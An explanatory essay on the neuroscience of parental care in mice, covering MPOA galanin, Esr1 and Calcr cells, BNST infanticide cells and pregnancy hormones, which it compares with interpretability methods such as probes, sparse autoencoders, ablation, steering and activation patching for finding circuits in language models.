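# Is caring behaviour a dedicated circuit in the brain, and could interpretability find one in AI models?

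## What would make a circuit for care "dedicated"?

Parental care is behaviour that feeds, protects, cleans or retrieves young. Male laboratory mice that have never mated usually attack or ignore a pup placed in their cage, whereas males whose own litter was born three days ago carry the pup to the nest, groom it and crouch over it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons*, offered unfamiliar pups to both groups. About 39% of the virgins attacked the pups and about 56% ignored them, while all the fathers retrieved them.

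Fathers and hostile virgin males probably both have the circuit for care, but seem to differ in how readily it becomes active. Kohl (2020), in *Parenting*, points out that virgin males become parental if they lose the organ that detects pheromones, which suggests that adults of both sexes already have a working circuit. Li and colleagues recorded from cells in the medial preoptic area (MPOA), the region of the hypothalamus that acts as the main hub for parental care in mammals studied so far, and found them more excitable in fathers than in hostile virgins. Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, had earlier identified a group of cells in the same region whose loss impairs care and whose activation promotes it.

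Results like these encourage talk of a "care circuit", and the phrase has begun to spread. A language model is a neural network that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it, and some of what it produces is considerate towards the reader. Interpretability researchers study what such networks compute internally, using tools that resemble those of neuroscientists. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI systems something like maternal instincts has added to the interest. Whether the comparison between brains and models is sound depends largely on what "care", "circuit" and "dedicated" mean.

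### Three things that "care" can mean

A mouse carrying a pup home is an example of a behaviour. The behaviour may come from a motivational state, a temporary condition, comparable to hunger, that makes the mouse seek out pups and put effort into reaching them. It may also reflect a disposition, a tendency that persists over time and appears in many situations.

Experiments can separate caring behaviour from the motivation to care. According to Kohl, connections from the MPOA to one area of the midbrain are critical for grooming pups, while connections to another midbrain area seem to control how motivated the animal is to interact with pups. *Neuroendocrine Regulation and Neural Circuitry of Parenthood* describes a similar division in mothers, with one route for motivation and another for movement. Stimulating a particular group of MPOA cells makes mice retrieve rubber pups as well as live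 ones. Kohl suggests that the stimulation may have raised parental motivation, which is plausible, but researchers can observe only the retrieving and must infer the motivation.

Evidence for a disposition has to cover a longer period. Wu and colleagues found that male mice still attacked pups 10 to 12 days after mating. At 17 to 20 days, just before the birth, none attacked and half showed care. By 25 to 27 days, all showed care. The change lasts until the pups are weaned. *Peripheral oxytocin injection modulates vomeronasal sensory activity and reduces pup-directed aggression* reports that males return to their former level of aggression after two months of social isolation, but does not give the data. A mouse father's care therefore looks more like a long-lasting state than a fixed trait.

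The useful questions about language models concern behaviour and disposition. Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits another individual, and it can be seen in a model's replies. For example, a model may urge someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or decline to help write a cruel message. An other-regarding disposition is a stable tendency to give weight to another's welfare when choosing, and the term makes no claim about feelings. One kind reply is poor evidence of such a disposition, since a kindly worded request can itself prompt a kind reply. Motivational states are harder to apply to language models. In animals, hormones, bodily needs and measurable effort help make the idea precise, but language models have no agreed counterpart to them.

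### Circuits, and five tests for a dedicated one

A circuit is a set of connected units, biological or artificial, that together carry out an identifiable function. Neuroscience and AI interpretability use the word in similar ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) applies it to subnetworks of a model that are responsible for specific behaviours. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. It treats the model as a graph of connected components, and calls a subset of the connections a faithful circuit if the model still performs the task when only that subset is working.

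A dedicated circuit serves one function and little else, which is more than either definition requires. I say "little else" because few parts of a brain do exactly one job, so dedication is a matter of degree. Kohl considered it an open question whether parenting has its own circuits or uses general-purpose social circuits when the animal's state and situation call for them. Five tests help to distinguish these possibilities.

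- Recruitment: the circuit is active when care occurs. A car's brake lights come on whenever the driver brakes, so they pass a test of recruitment for braking, although they do nothing to slow the car.
- Necessity: removing the circuit impairs care. Take the chain off a bicycle and pedalling no longer turns the wheel.
- Sufficiency: activating the circuit produces care. Touch together the two wires behind a doorbell's button and the bell rings, with nobody at the door.
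- Selectivity: other functions are spared. Unscrewing a bulb darkens one lamp and leaves the refrigerator running, whereas switching off the mains stops both.
- Generality: the result holds across recipients and situations. A smoke alarm that responds to burnt toast but not to a smouldering sofa has failed this one.

### Why one test is never enough

Cutting a radio's power cable stops the music, but the cable isn't dedicated to music, because the news and the weather forecast need it too. In an interview for Web of Stories, the psychologist Richard Gregory imagined a radio that starts to howl when someone takes a part out. The remaining parts produce the howl, so it doesn't show that the missing part was a howl suppressor.

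Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran this kind of experiment on a machine whose workings engineers know completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, a chip with 3,510 transistors, and treated three games as its behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped exactly one game when removed. These transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which one game happened to need at a point where the others did not. A neuroscientist who found cells like them might wrongly conclude that they were dedicated to Donkey Kong.

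If a circuit controls aggression, tampering with it will change aggression, but a change in aggression after tampering does not show that the circuit controls it. *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior* calls this logical error the fallacy of the converse and warns that modern tools make it easy to commit because they alter behaviour so reliably.

Showing that a circuit can produce a behaviour doesn't show how much of the normal behaviour it explains. Dickinson, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *From Reductionism Toward Integration*, describe a part of the hypothalamus where stimulation makes a mouse attack whatever is in front of it, even an inanimate object. These cells can drive attack, but it remains unclear how much they explain of ordinary fighting, which depends heavily on who the opponent is. A part of the brain can also be sufficient for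 a function without being necessary for it. A number of studies had found that the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, was unnecessary for retrieving memories, but *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* points out that activating it can be sufficient for retrieval. Such studies show only that a part is dispensable under the conditions of the experiment, perhaps because something else can do the job there.

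A circuit can pass both tests without clearly being dedicated, and hunger may be the best example. The AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus, come about as close to a switch as anything in the brain. Dickinson and colleagues recount that adult mice without these cells stopped eating and died, and that well-fed mice ate as if starved when researchers stimulated the cells. But stimulation also lowers the energy the body spends, and stimulating the cells' fibres in the medial amygdala makes a resident male less inclined to attack an intruder. These effects could be extra functions, which would count against dedication, or they could be part of hunger itself, since a starving animal has good reason to save energy and avoid fights. The answer depends on how broadly we define hunger. The same difficulty will come up with care, since an animal looking after pups also has good reason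 to stop fighting.

### Double dissociation

The usual way to show both necessity and selectivity is a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023) states that if damage to area A impairs function 1 but not function 2, and damage to area B impairs function 2 but not function 1, then one may assume that the two areas function relatively independently. Its standard example is language, where damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

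The numbers in the table are invented. They describe mice that have ten pups to retrieve and ten pieces of hidden food to find.

| Cells removed (invented data) | Pups retrieved, out of 10 | Food found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| Group A | 2 | 9 |
| Group B | 9 | 3 |
| Group C | 3 | 3 |

Removing group A stops the mice retrieving pups but leaves foraging intact. That result alone would not show that group A is specific to care, because retrieving pups may just be the harder task, in which case almost any damage would impair it before foraging. Removing group B rules out this explanation, because those mice retrieve pups perfectly well but cannot find their food. Group C is like the power cable, because both behaviours need it.

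Critics of the method include Ramminger and colleagues, who cite the neurologist Kurt Goldstein's observations that brain damage seldom abolishes one function and leaves all others intact, and that patients often recover part of what they lost. Both observations fit a function spread over a network better than one confined to a single place. *Systemic neuropsychology* adds that double dissociations can arise in distributed systems, including artificial neural networks, that have no separable modules in any strong sense. In the Atari chip, for example, one transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong and another whose loss stops only Space Invaders make a perfect double dissociation, though neither is dedicated to its game. Testing a wider set of tasks would reveal this. A double dissociation between care and foraging is therefore useful evidence, but it is much stronger if care also separates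 from mating, fighting and general social interest, and if the separation holds for more than one kind of recipient.

### The two toolkits

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers use much the same methods. They observe a system, remove parts of it, activate parts of it and, at least in models, swap parts between runs.

One common way to measure brain activity uses Fos, a protein that many neurons make after a burst of activity. The experimenter lets a mouse care for pups, then examines its brain tissue and counts the cells in which the Fos gene has switched on. The method surveys the whole brain, but Kohl cautions that it is slow, on a scale of minutes to hours, and only an indirect sign of firing. Calcium imaging is faster. The cells carry a protein that glows more brightly when they are active, and an optical fibre picks up the light while the animal behaves. Li and colleagues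 used it to follow the same males as they went from hostile virgins to fathers.

Researchers who monitor a model start with its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and represents each as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns across many activations that stand for a concept or trait. A simple way to find one for compassion is to average the activations on compassionate texts and subtract the average on indifferent texts.

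A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether the user is in distress, from a model's activations. Sawant and Krejčí compare probes to thermometers inserted into the network. A thermometer measures heat without producing it, and a probe can likewise detect information that the model never uses, so Zhang and colleagues rate probing as weak evidence about causes.

A probe finds only what the researcher has labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small extra network that splits activations into many features, few of them active at once and often with a recognisable meaning. Given an activation vector x, the SAE computes a list of feature strengths a and tries to rebuild x from them, with the result x̂. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

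‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the error in the rebuilt vector, ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths (ignoring sign), and λ sets how strongly training favours using few features. The list of features is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the original vector. An SAE never rebuilds the vector perfectly, so its account of the model is approximate and can miss things. Newer methods train a second model to describe activations in ordinary sentences; *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) lists several.

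Researchers first removed parts of the brain with lesions, destroying tissue by surgery, electric current or chemicals. An electrical lesion kills every type of cell at the site. Dickinson and colleagues describe how genetic tools later let researchers target only cells that carry a chosen marker, for instance with a virus that makes a toxin only in those cells. However, some cells that take part in care lack the marker, and some cells that have it do something else. The corresponding method in AI models is ablation, in which researchers silence a neuron, feature or direction, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measure what the model loses. To ablate a direction v of length one, they subtract from the activation vector h the part that lies along v, leaving h − (h·v)v.

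Researchers have two main methods for driving cells. In optogenetics, chosen cells receive a gene for a light-sensitive channel, and light from an implanted fibre makes them fire within a fraction of a second. In chemogenetics, the cells receive an artificial receptor that responds to a particular drug. This method acts more slowly but needs no fibre. Variants of both can silence cells instead. The effects of such temporary interventions can be hard to attribute to the targeted area. The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* reports on experiments in rats and songbirds in which briefly stimulating or silencing one area may have changed behaviour by disturbing distant areas.

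The equivalent in a model is steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

In this formula, h is the activation vector at a chosen layer, v is the direction, α is a number that sets the strength of the push, and h′ is the altered vector that the rest of the model processes. For example, using three numbers instead of thousands, if h = (2, 0, 1), v = (0, 1, 0) and α = 3, then h′ = (2, 3, 1). A negative α pushes the other way. If v came from compassionate and indifferent texts, a positive α should make the output more compassionate, and checking whether it does would test sufficiency. Too large an α tends to ruin the text.

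Activation patching has no close counterpart in neuroscience, because researchers can't take a mouse through the same moment twice with a single cell changed, as they routinely can with a model. They run the model on two contrasting inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes to match the run the activations came from. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs "Seattle" when asked where the Space Needle is. Scrambling the tokens for "Space Needle" makes that answer much less likely. Researchers then restore the original activations at one layer and one token at a time to find which ones bring the answer back.

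Patching provides some of the strongest available evidence about causes inside a model, but its results depend on which two inputs are compared. If a researcher looking for care compared a message from a frightened user with one from a calm user, patching would locate whatever differs between the two runs. That could be the model's regard for the user or only its recognition of frightened words.

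## Which brain cells control parental care?

Researchers first traced parental care to the medial preoptic area (MPOA) in the 1970s and 1980s, when they destroyed the region in female rats and the rats stopped retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests. Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, note that the rats had no gross problems with movement or perception, so clumsiness did not explain the change. Later lesion studies in mice found much the same. Stimulating the region with an electric current, or delivering hormones directly to it, could bring out maternal behaviour in virgin females and even in males.

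An electric lesion in the MPOA also cuts nerve fibres passing through it, and those fibres may connect areas unrelated to it. Some researchers therefore switched to toxins that kill cell bodies but spare passing fibres. *Wired for motherhood* reports that these lesions still sharply reduced retrieval and nursing, and that the pups lost a lot of weight. The lesions also damaged part of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), a neighbouring region that links the amygdala and the smell system to the hypothalamus.

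Even these lesions could not single out one of the MPOA's many cell types. *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* (Tsuneoka and Funato, 2021) cites a survey that sorted the area's neurons by the genes they use and found 23 excitatory and 43 inhibitory groups. To find the groups that matter for care, researchers needed a way to mark the active cells.

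### From a region to a cell type

Wu and colleagues let virgin females, mothers and fathers look after pups, then stained the MPOA for Fos, which marks active cells, and for a series of other genes. Galanin matched Fos best, appearing in 44% of the active cells in mothers, 38% in virgin females and 33% in fathers. Kohl puts galanin cells at about 20% of MPOA neurons, so they were roughly twice as common among the active cells as in the region overall. But more than half of the active cells had no galanin, and only 17 to 27% of the galanin cells showed signs of activity.

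The team then injected the MPOA with a virus that makes a toxin only in galanin cells. On average, this killed about 60% of the MPOA's galanin cells. Galanin cells in neighbouring areas survived, as did an unrelated group of MPOA cells that the team counted as a check.

Wu and colleagues compared 15 virgin females that had lost more than half of their galanin cells with 15 controls. The females with losses retrieved pups less, crouched over them less and built nests less, and many attacked the pups. In the test of mothers, controls retrieved all four pups, while most mothers with similar losses did not retrieve all four. The effect was just as large in males. Three weeks after mating, 9 of 12 control males were caring for pups, compared with 2 of 14 males that had lost more than half of these cells.

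Injecting a virus and killing cells might impair care no matter which cells die. To check, the team killed about 70% of another group of MPOA cells, those that make an enzyme needed for dopamine, and these males cared for pups normally. This result makes it much more likely that the loss of galanin cells in particular impaired care.

However, the number of galanin cells that mice lost was only loosely related to how much their care declined. Across 23 virgin females, the correlation between the number of surviving galanin cells and the time spent on maternal behaviour was 0.46, so cell numbers accounted for about a fifth (0.21) of the variation. Some of the rest must be ordinary variation between mice, but it may also have mattered which galanin cells survived.

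To test whether activating galanin cells was sufficient for parental care, the team put light-sensitive channels into about 60% of these cells in virgin males. Blue light came on whenever a male touched a pup with its snout. Six of these males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without the light, but in only 2 of 18 trials with it. With the light on, they often groomed the pup at length, but they did not retrieve it, crouch over it or build a nest. In fathers, the light increased grooming but reduced crouching.

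Stimulating the cells can make a male groom a pup that he would otherwise attack. The stimulation began only after he had reached the pup, so the experiment could not show whether it would also make him seek one out.

### From a cell type to its connections

In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) traced the galanin cells' connections with a modified rabies virus. The virus travels backwards across a single connection, so it marks the cells that send signals to a chosen group. They found that the galanin cells receive direct input from more than 20 brain areas. About a fifth of the input cells were in the MPOA itself.

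The galanin cells also send fibres to about 20 areas, but each cell seems to have one main target. When the team injected differently coloured tracers into two target areas, few galanin cells picked up both colours. The team could therefore study the cells separately by target, and they concentrated on three targets.

The first was the periaqueductal grey (PAG), a midbrain area that helps organise the movements of instinctive behaviour. Galanin cells that project there became active when mice groomed pups. Stimulating their fibres increased grooming in both sexes and stopped virgin males from attacking. Silencing them in virgin females reduced grooming.

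Fibres to the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a source of dopamine for the brain's reward system, instead affected how motivated mice were to reach pups. The team measured this by putting a barrier that the mice could climb between them and the pups. Stimulating the fibres made mice cross more often, and silencing them made virgin females cross less often. Neither changed how the mice treated pups once they were across. Stimulated virgin males, for example, crossed more often but still attacked the pups.

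The team interpret the VTA result as an increase in parental drive because these cells are normally active only around pups. The males' behaviour makes this interpretation less certain, since an animal can be eager to reach a pup without being inclined to look after it. The recordings are also inconclusive. The VTA-projecting cells showed no significant change during care, only a weak response on entering the nest in 4 of 12 mice.

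Experiments on the two sets of fibres show a double dissociation within care. Changing the PAG fibres affects grooming but not barrier crossing, and changing the VTA fibres affects barrier crossing but not grooming.

Galanin cells that project to the medial amygdala, which processes social odours, were active through most of an episode of care. Stimulating their fibres did not change how mice treated pups, but males became less likely to attack other males, and females spent less time sniffing a male intruder. Being less interested in other adults may help a parent stay on task. Silencing the fibres had no effect, so there is evidence that they can reduce contact with adults but not that they are necessary for reducing it. Kohl and colleagues suggest that the fibres may have been so quiet in virgin females that there was little activity to silence.

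Recordings from the galanin cells as a whole showed activity while mice sniffed, groomed and retrieved pups, but not while they crouched over pups or built nests. This was surprising because killing the cells had reduced both behaviours. One explanation is that a mouse that never gathers its pups has little reason to crouch. Jamieson and Kohl suggest another, that the cells may represent a state that makes caring actions more likely, more than they encode any particular action.

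### One episode, from cry to grooming

The sequence below combines results from many experiments, mostly on female mice and rats, because no experiment has followed a single act of care through the whole brain. Jamieson and Kohl describe most of the steps.

A pup that has strayed from the nest makes ultrasonic calls. Female mice rely on the left auditory cortex and a neighbouring cortical area to recognise these calls. A second route carries signals from the calls through the thalamus to cells in the hypothalamus that release the hormone oxytocin. Signals from the pup's odour travel from the nose to the olfactory bulb, then to the medial amygdala and the BNST, both of which connect with the MPOA.

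Depriving a mother of one sense makes little difference to her care, but depriving her of two or more severely impairs it. In mother mice, a pup's odour and calls together switch on Fos in more of the MPOA and BNST than either does alone. Researchers know little about how the MPOA processes these signals. One set of galanin fibres, which runs to the perifornical area, a nearby part of the hypothalamus, responds to live pups and to their odour, but not to recorded calls or pup-shaped objects.

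A pup's cry also seems unpleasant. Distress calls activate a pathway from the BNST to the lateral habenula, an area whose cells respond to unpleasant events. The same cells are active during retrieval, and damaging or silencing the habenula disrupts retrieval in first-time mothers. Perhaps a mother fetches a crying pup partly because the crying bothers her.

Some MPOA cells become more active just before the mouse sets off, and they affect dopamine cells in the VTA indirectly. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* (Miyamichi, 2024) reports that these MPOA cells are mostly inhibitory, and that most of their VTA targets are probably inhibitory too. Those targets normally suppress the dopamine cells, so inhibiting them lets the dopamine cells become more active, a process called disinhibition.

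The dopamine cells send signals to the nucleus accumbens, another part of the reward system. In virgin female mice that are learning to retrieve pups, dopamine cell activity peaks on contact with a pup and shrinks as the mice become more skilled. If researchers silence the cells at the moment of contact, the mice retrieve less well on later occasions, so dopamine seems to help them learn. Pups can be a powerful reward for mother rats, which will press a lever to get them and in one comparison pressed more for pups than for cocaine.

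Touch matters once the mouse reaches the pup. Numbing the area around a rat's mouth impairs retrieval. The PAG then contributes to the movements. Galanin fibres to the PAG promote grooming, and fibres from a broader group of inhibitory MPOA cells promote retrieval. Kohl and colleagues found that the galanin fibres connect to inhibitory PAG cells, so grooming probably also begins by disinhibition. In rats, damage towards the front of the PAG disrupts retrieval, whereas damage further back reduces the mother's arched nursing posture. Beyond the PAG, the route from a caring state to a particular sequence of movements is still largely unmapped.

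### Overlapping labels for the same region

Labels other than galanin also identify MPOA cells that matter for care. The two most studied are Esr1, the gene for an oestrogen receptor, and Calcr, the gene for the calcitonin receptor.

Activating Esr1 cells makes females retrieve pups, and silencing them impairs retrieval. *Reproductive function and behaviors* describes experiments in which silencing the cells during the approach reduced contact with the pup, and silencing them during retrieval kept females from completing it. Once a female was already crouching over her pups, silencing the cells had no effect. This agrees with the recordings from galanin cells, which were quiet during crouching.

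Jamieson and Kohl report that about 80% of galanin cells also have Esr1. But more than half of all MPOA neurons have Esr1, and most of those lack galanin. Kohl therefore doubts that manipulating so many of the region's neurons is much of an improvement on older methods, which affected every cell.

The Calcr cells are a narrower group. In mothers, 70 to 85% of them also have Esr1, but only about 20% have galanin. Activating them reduces attacks on pups and promotes care, and silencing them disrupts maternal behaviour. Reducing the activity of the Calcr gene in the MPOA partly impairs mothers' care in risky surroundings, which suggests that the receptor contributes to care as well as marking the cells. Miyamichi calls the Calcr cells the most clearly defined population for parental behaviour so far.

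Researchers do not yet know how the groups defined by their genes correspond to the groups that Kohl and colleagues defined by their targets.

### The cells that oppose care

A mouse that is not caring for a pup may be ignoring it or attacking it, and separate cells control attacks. Mei, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Antagonistic circuits mediating infanticide and maternal care in female mice*, found some of these cells among those that have Esr1 in the principal nucleus of the BNST. They studied a strain of mice in which virgin females often kill pups.

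The team listed areas connected to the MPOA, then stimulated seven candidates in live mice to see which would cause an attack, according to NYU Langone Health, where they work. Blocking the principal nucleus prevented infanticide nearly 100% of the time. Activating it made both virgins and mothers kill pups in nearly all trials, with the attack beginning within a second. The mice rarely attacked other adults.

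Jamieson and Kohl also describe lesions of the BNST that disrupted pup retrieval in mother rats, so some parts of the region, or some cells within it, probably support care while others suppress it.

The BNST attack cells and the MPOA's Esr1 cells inhibit each other. In slices of brain tissue, activating the fibres of either group produced inhibitory currents in most cells of the other. Miyamichi reports that in live mice, activating the fibres from the MPOA to the BNST inhibited infanticide, while silencing them led to it. Activating or silencing the fibres running the other way had the opposite effects. The MPOA cells were more excitable in mothers than in virgins, and the BNST cells were less excitable.

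Two groups of cells that inhibit each other strongly can work as a switch. Let a be the activity of the care cells and b the activity of the attack cells. Each group has a drive of its own, D_a or D_b, and loses w units of activity for every unit of activity in the other group. Activity cannot fall below zero, so:

a = max(0, D_a − w·b)

b = max(0, D_b − w·a)

These numbers are invented. Suppose w is 2, and a hostile virgin has a drive of 4 for care and 10 for attack. The attack cells settle at 10, and the care cells fall silent because 4 − 2 × 10 is below zero. If motherhood changes the drives to 10 for care and 4 for attack, the care cells settle at 10 and the attack cells fall silent. If inhibition were much weaker, say w = 0.25, both groups would stay active in the virgin, with care cells at 1.6 and attack cells at 9.6.

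Strong inhibition also makes the outcome depend on earlier activity. If the drives are 10 for care and 8 for attack, whichever group is already active can keep the other's activity at zero. Only a large change in drive then switches which group is active.

The model also reproduces the effect of stimulating a mother's attack cells with light. The light raises their drive far above 4, which silences the care cells. When the light goes off, the drive falls back to 4 and the care cells recover. *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis* describes this pattern in Mei and colleagues' experiment, where maternal behaviour returned to normal once the stimulation stopped. The result is consistent with a switch, but it would also be consistent with inhibition too weak to fully silence either group.

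Lesions in male mice support the same conclusion. In *Distinct preoptic-BST nuclei dissociate paternal and infanticidal behavior in mice*, Tsuneoka and colleagues (2015) destroyed the central part of the MPOA in fathers, and the fathers became infanticidal. Destroying the rhomboid nucleus of the BNST inhibited infanticide in virgin males. From Fos expression in these two areas, the researchers could tell afterwards whether a male had been in a paternal or an infanticidal state with more than 95% accuracy.

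In Wu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, fathers that lost most of their galanin cells stopped caring for pups but did not attack them. The results may differ because the two methods removed different cells. The lesions would also have destroyed Esr1 cells that lack galanin and may inhibit the attack cells. Wu and colleagues' virus spared those Esr1 cells and some of the galanin cells.

Another group of cells that opposes parental care lies in the perifornical area and makes the signalling molecule urocortin-3. In *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression*, Autry, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that these cells were active when males or females attacked pups, but not during other kinds of aggression. Inhibiting the cells in virgin males suppressed attacks, and activating them in virgin females disrupted care. Their effect depends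 on where the signals go. Stimulating fibres to one target made mice investigate pups less, to another made them recoil, and to a third, the amygdalohippocampal area, made them attack.

The urocortin-3 cells receive direct input from the MPOA's galanin cells, nearly all of which are inhibitory. A parent's galanin cells may therefore suppress neglect as well as attack. The urocortin-3 cells also receive input from neurons involved in stress, so stress may disrupt care through them.

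Other parts of the brain can influence both the cells that promote care and those that suppress it. In *Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues found that one set of serotonin cells projects to the MPOA and promotes care in mothers, while a separate set projects to the BNST and keeps virgin females from interacting with pups.

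### How the cells score

The table scores cells on recruitment, necessity and sufficiency, for care in the first three rows and for hostility towards pups in the last two.

| Cells | Recruitment | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPOA galanin | Active in sniffing, grooming and retrieving; quiet in crouching and nest building | Strong: care collapses in most mice that lose over half | Partial: grooming only, though attacks stop |
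| MPOA Esr1 | Active before and during retrieval | Good for approach and retrieval; none for crouching already under way | Good for retrieval |
| MPOA Calcr | Active in mothers and in other carers | Good for maternal care | Good: fewer attacks and more care |
| BNST Esr1 | Active in hostile sniffing and attack | Strong: attacks nearly vanish | Strong: attack within a second |
| Perifornical urocortin-3 | Active in attacks on pups | Good in virgin males | Partial: mostly neglect and mild aggression |

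The best-supported finding about the galanin cells is that they are necessary for care, and the weakest is that activating them is enough to produce it. The contrast with the BNST cells may arise partly because an attack is a single short act, whereas care consists of several acts that must be done in a sensible order, some of them for long periods. Activating cells with light also makes many of them fire together in a pattern that may never occur naturally. Wu and colleagues suggest that some parts of care may need other cells to be active at the same time. Tsuneoka and Funato list an experiment consistent with this, in which activating the MPOA's inhibitory cells as a whole increased both retrieval and nest building.

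Kohl goes further and argues that no population of neurons can be strictly necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, because behaviours arise from activity across the whole brain. That is right if "sufficient" means sufficient without the rest of the brain. The tests use a weaker standard, and they show that changing the galanin cells has a large effect on whether a mouse cares for a pup when the rest of the brain is intact and the pup is within reach.

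### Beyond mice and rats

Marmosets are small monkeys in which fathers and older siblings help carry the infants. Jamieson and Kohl include them, along with sheep, among the animals in which interfering with the MPOA disrupts care. They also report that the marmoset cells associated with parenting partly overlap with those associated with mating. The disruption of care in marmosets extends the old lesion finding to a primate, but it implicates the region rather than particular types of cell, for which the evidence still comes mainly from mice.

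Evidence from people is more indirect. In brain scans, signals from infants activate parts of the reward system in mothers, often more strongly when the infant is their own. This is evidence only that the reward system is recruited, and it isn't evidence about the MPOA. Humans also have an MPOA and a BNST, but Dayu Lin, senior author on the infanticide study, says in NYU Langone Health's account that it is still unclear whether they do the same jobs as in rodents.

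Outside mammals, researchers have begun to study cichlid fish and poison frogs, some of which carry their tadpoles. Jamieson and Kohl see early signs of shared principles in these animals. Work on another fish, the medaka, suggests that galanin cells don't always serve care. In *Male-predominant galanin mediates androgen-dependent aggressive chases in medaka*, Yamashita, Takeuchi and colleagues (2020) found a group of galanin cells in the medaka MPOA that occurs almost only in males and depends on male hormones. Males that could not make galanin chased other males much less. The comparison with mice is imperfect because the medaka experiment removed the molecule, while the mouse experiments killed or stimulated the cells that make it.

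## What switches parental care on and off?

Mice can look after pups long before they have any of their own. Jamieson and Kohl describe laboratory mice that start to do so between the 14th and 15th days of life, regardless of their earlier social experience and without needing ovarian hormones. At about the same time, the galanin neurons of the MPOA start to respond to pups. This seems to happen because microglia, the brain's immune cells, prune the neurons' immature inputs.

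Before puberty, both sexes care for pups. After puberty, many females still do, but most males attack or ignore them. Treating males with sex hormones makes later attacks more likely and alters signalling in part of the BNST, the region containing cells that drive attacks on pups. Puberty seems to make males more likely to attack pups and less likely to care for them, without removing the circuit for care.

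### Pregnancy retunes the galanin neurons

A female mouse's behaviour towards pups changes before she gives birth. In *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023) tested females with pups at intervals before, during and after pregnancy. Virgins took nearly eight minutes on average to retrieve a pup, while females on day 18 of pregnancy, shortly before birth, took about 40 seconds. The pregnant females also crouched over the pups and spent most of the test in the nest.

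Practice might explain some of this, because these females had met pups many times. The team therefore removed the ovaries of another group and gave them repeated encounters with pups. That group's retrieval, crouching and time in the nest did not improve in the same way, but females that met their first pup on day 18 did show the improvement.

Two ovarian hormones, oestradiol and progesterone, rise steeply during pregnancy. Each binds to a receptor inside the cell that changes which genes are active. When Ammari and colleagues deleted either receptor from the MPOA, virgins treated pups as before, but pregnancy no longer improved their care. Deleting either receptor from the galanin neurons alone had the same effect. These females were still impaired after giving birth, so the hormonal events of birth could not make up for the missed effects of the pregnancy hormones. They made first contact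 with pups as quickly as other females did, which suggests they had no trouble finding them.

The team recorded from galanin neurons in brain slices to see what the hormones do to the cells. By day 18, the neurons fired less at rest, and more of them were silent. But they were also more excitable, meaning the same input made them fire more, and strong input was less likely to overload them and stop them firing. They received more excitatory signals and had grown more dendritic spines, the small bumps where many such signals arrive.

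Deleting the oestrogen receptor prevented the silencing and the extra excitability but not the new inputs, while deleting the progesterone receptor prevented only the new inputs. The two hormones therefore act independently on the same type of cell, with oestradiol adjusting how readily it fires and progesterone adding connections. Losing either receptor abolished the improvement in care, so the improvement depends on both.

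Ammari and colleagues suggest that quieter neurons go with better care because a pup's signal stands out more against a lower resting rate. As an invented example, suppose a neuron fires 8 times a second at rest and 12 times a second when the mouse sniffs a pup, which is an increase of half. If pregnancy lowers the resting rate to 2 and the neuron now fires 10 times a second in response to the pup, its rate rises fivefold. Recordings from live mice fit this idea, because galanin neurons responded to pups more strongly and more selectively in late pregnancy.

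The recordings also complicate the test of recruitment. A smaller fraction of the galanin neurons was active during retrieval and grooming on day 18 than before pregnancy, even though the females had become much better at retrieving. Judging the neurons' importance by the number of active cells would have led to the conclusion that they mattered less.

The order of the hormones matters as well as the amount. Jamieson and Kohl report that in rats without ovaries, oestradiol makes care begin sooner, whereas progesterone alone does not. But four to ten days of progesterone beforehand reduces the dose of oestradiol they need. In mice, oestradiol brings on maternal behaviour within hours of progesterone withdrawal, which resembles what happens around birth.

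### Prolactin and the cells that respond only in mothers

Prolactin is best known for stimulating milk production, but mouse mothers also need it to act in the brain if they are to care for their pups. In a 2017 experiment reported by Neuroscience News, Rosemary Brown, Mari Aoki and colleagues deleted the prolactin receptor from MPOA neurons in adult female mice. All the mothers abandoned their pups soon after birth. According to Jamieson and Kohl, they could still produce milk, so the deletion had not simply left them unable to feed their pups.

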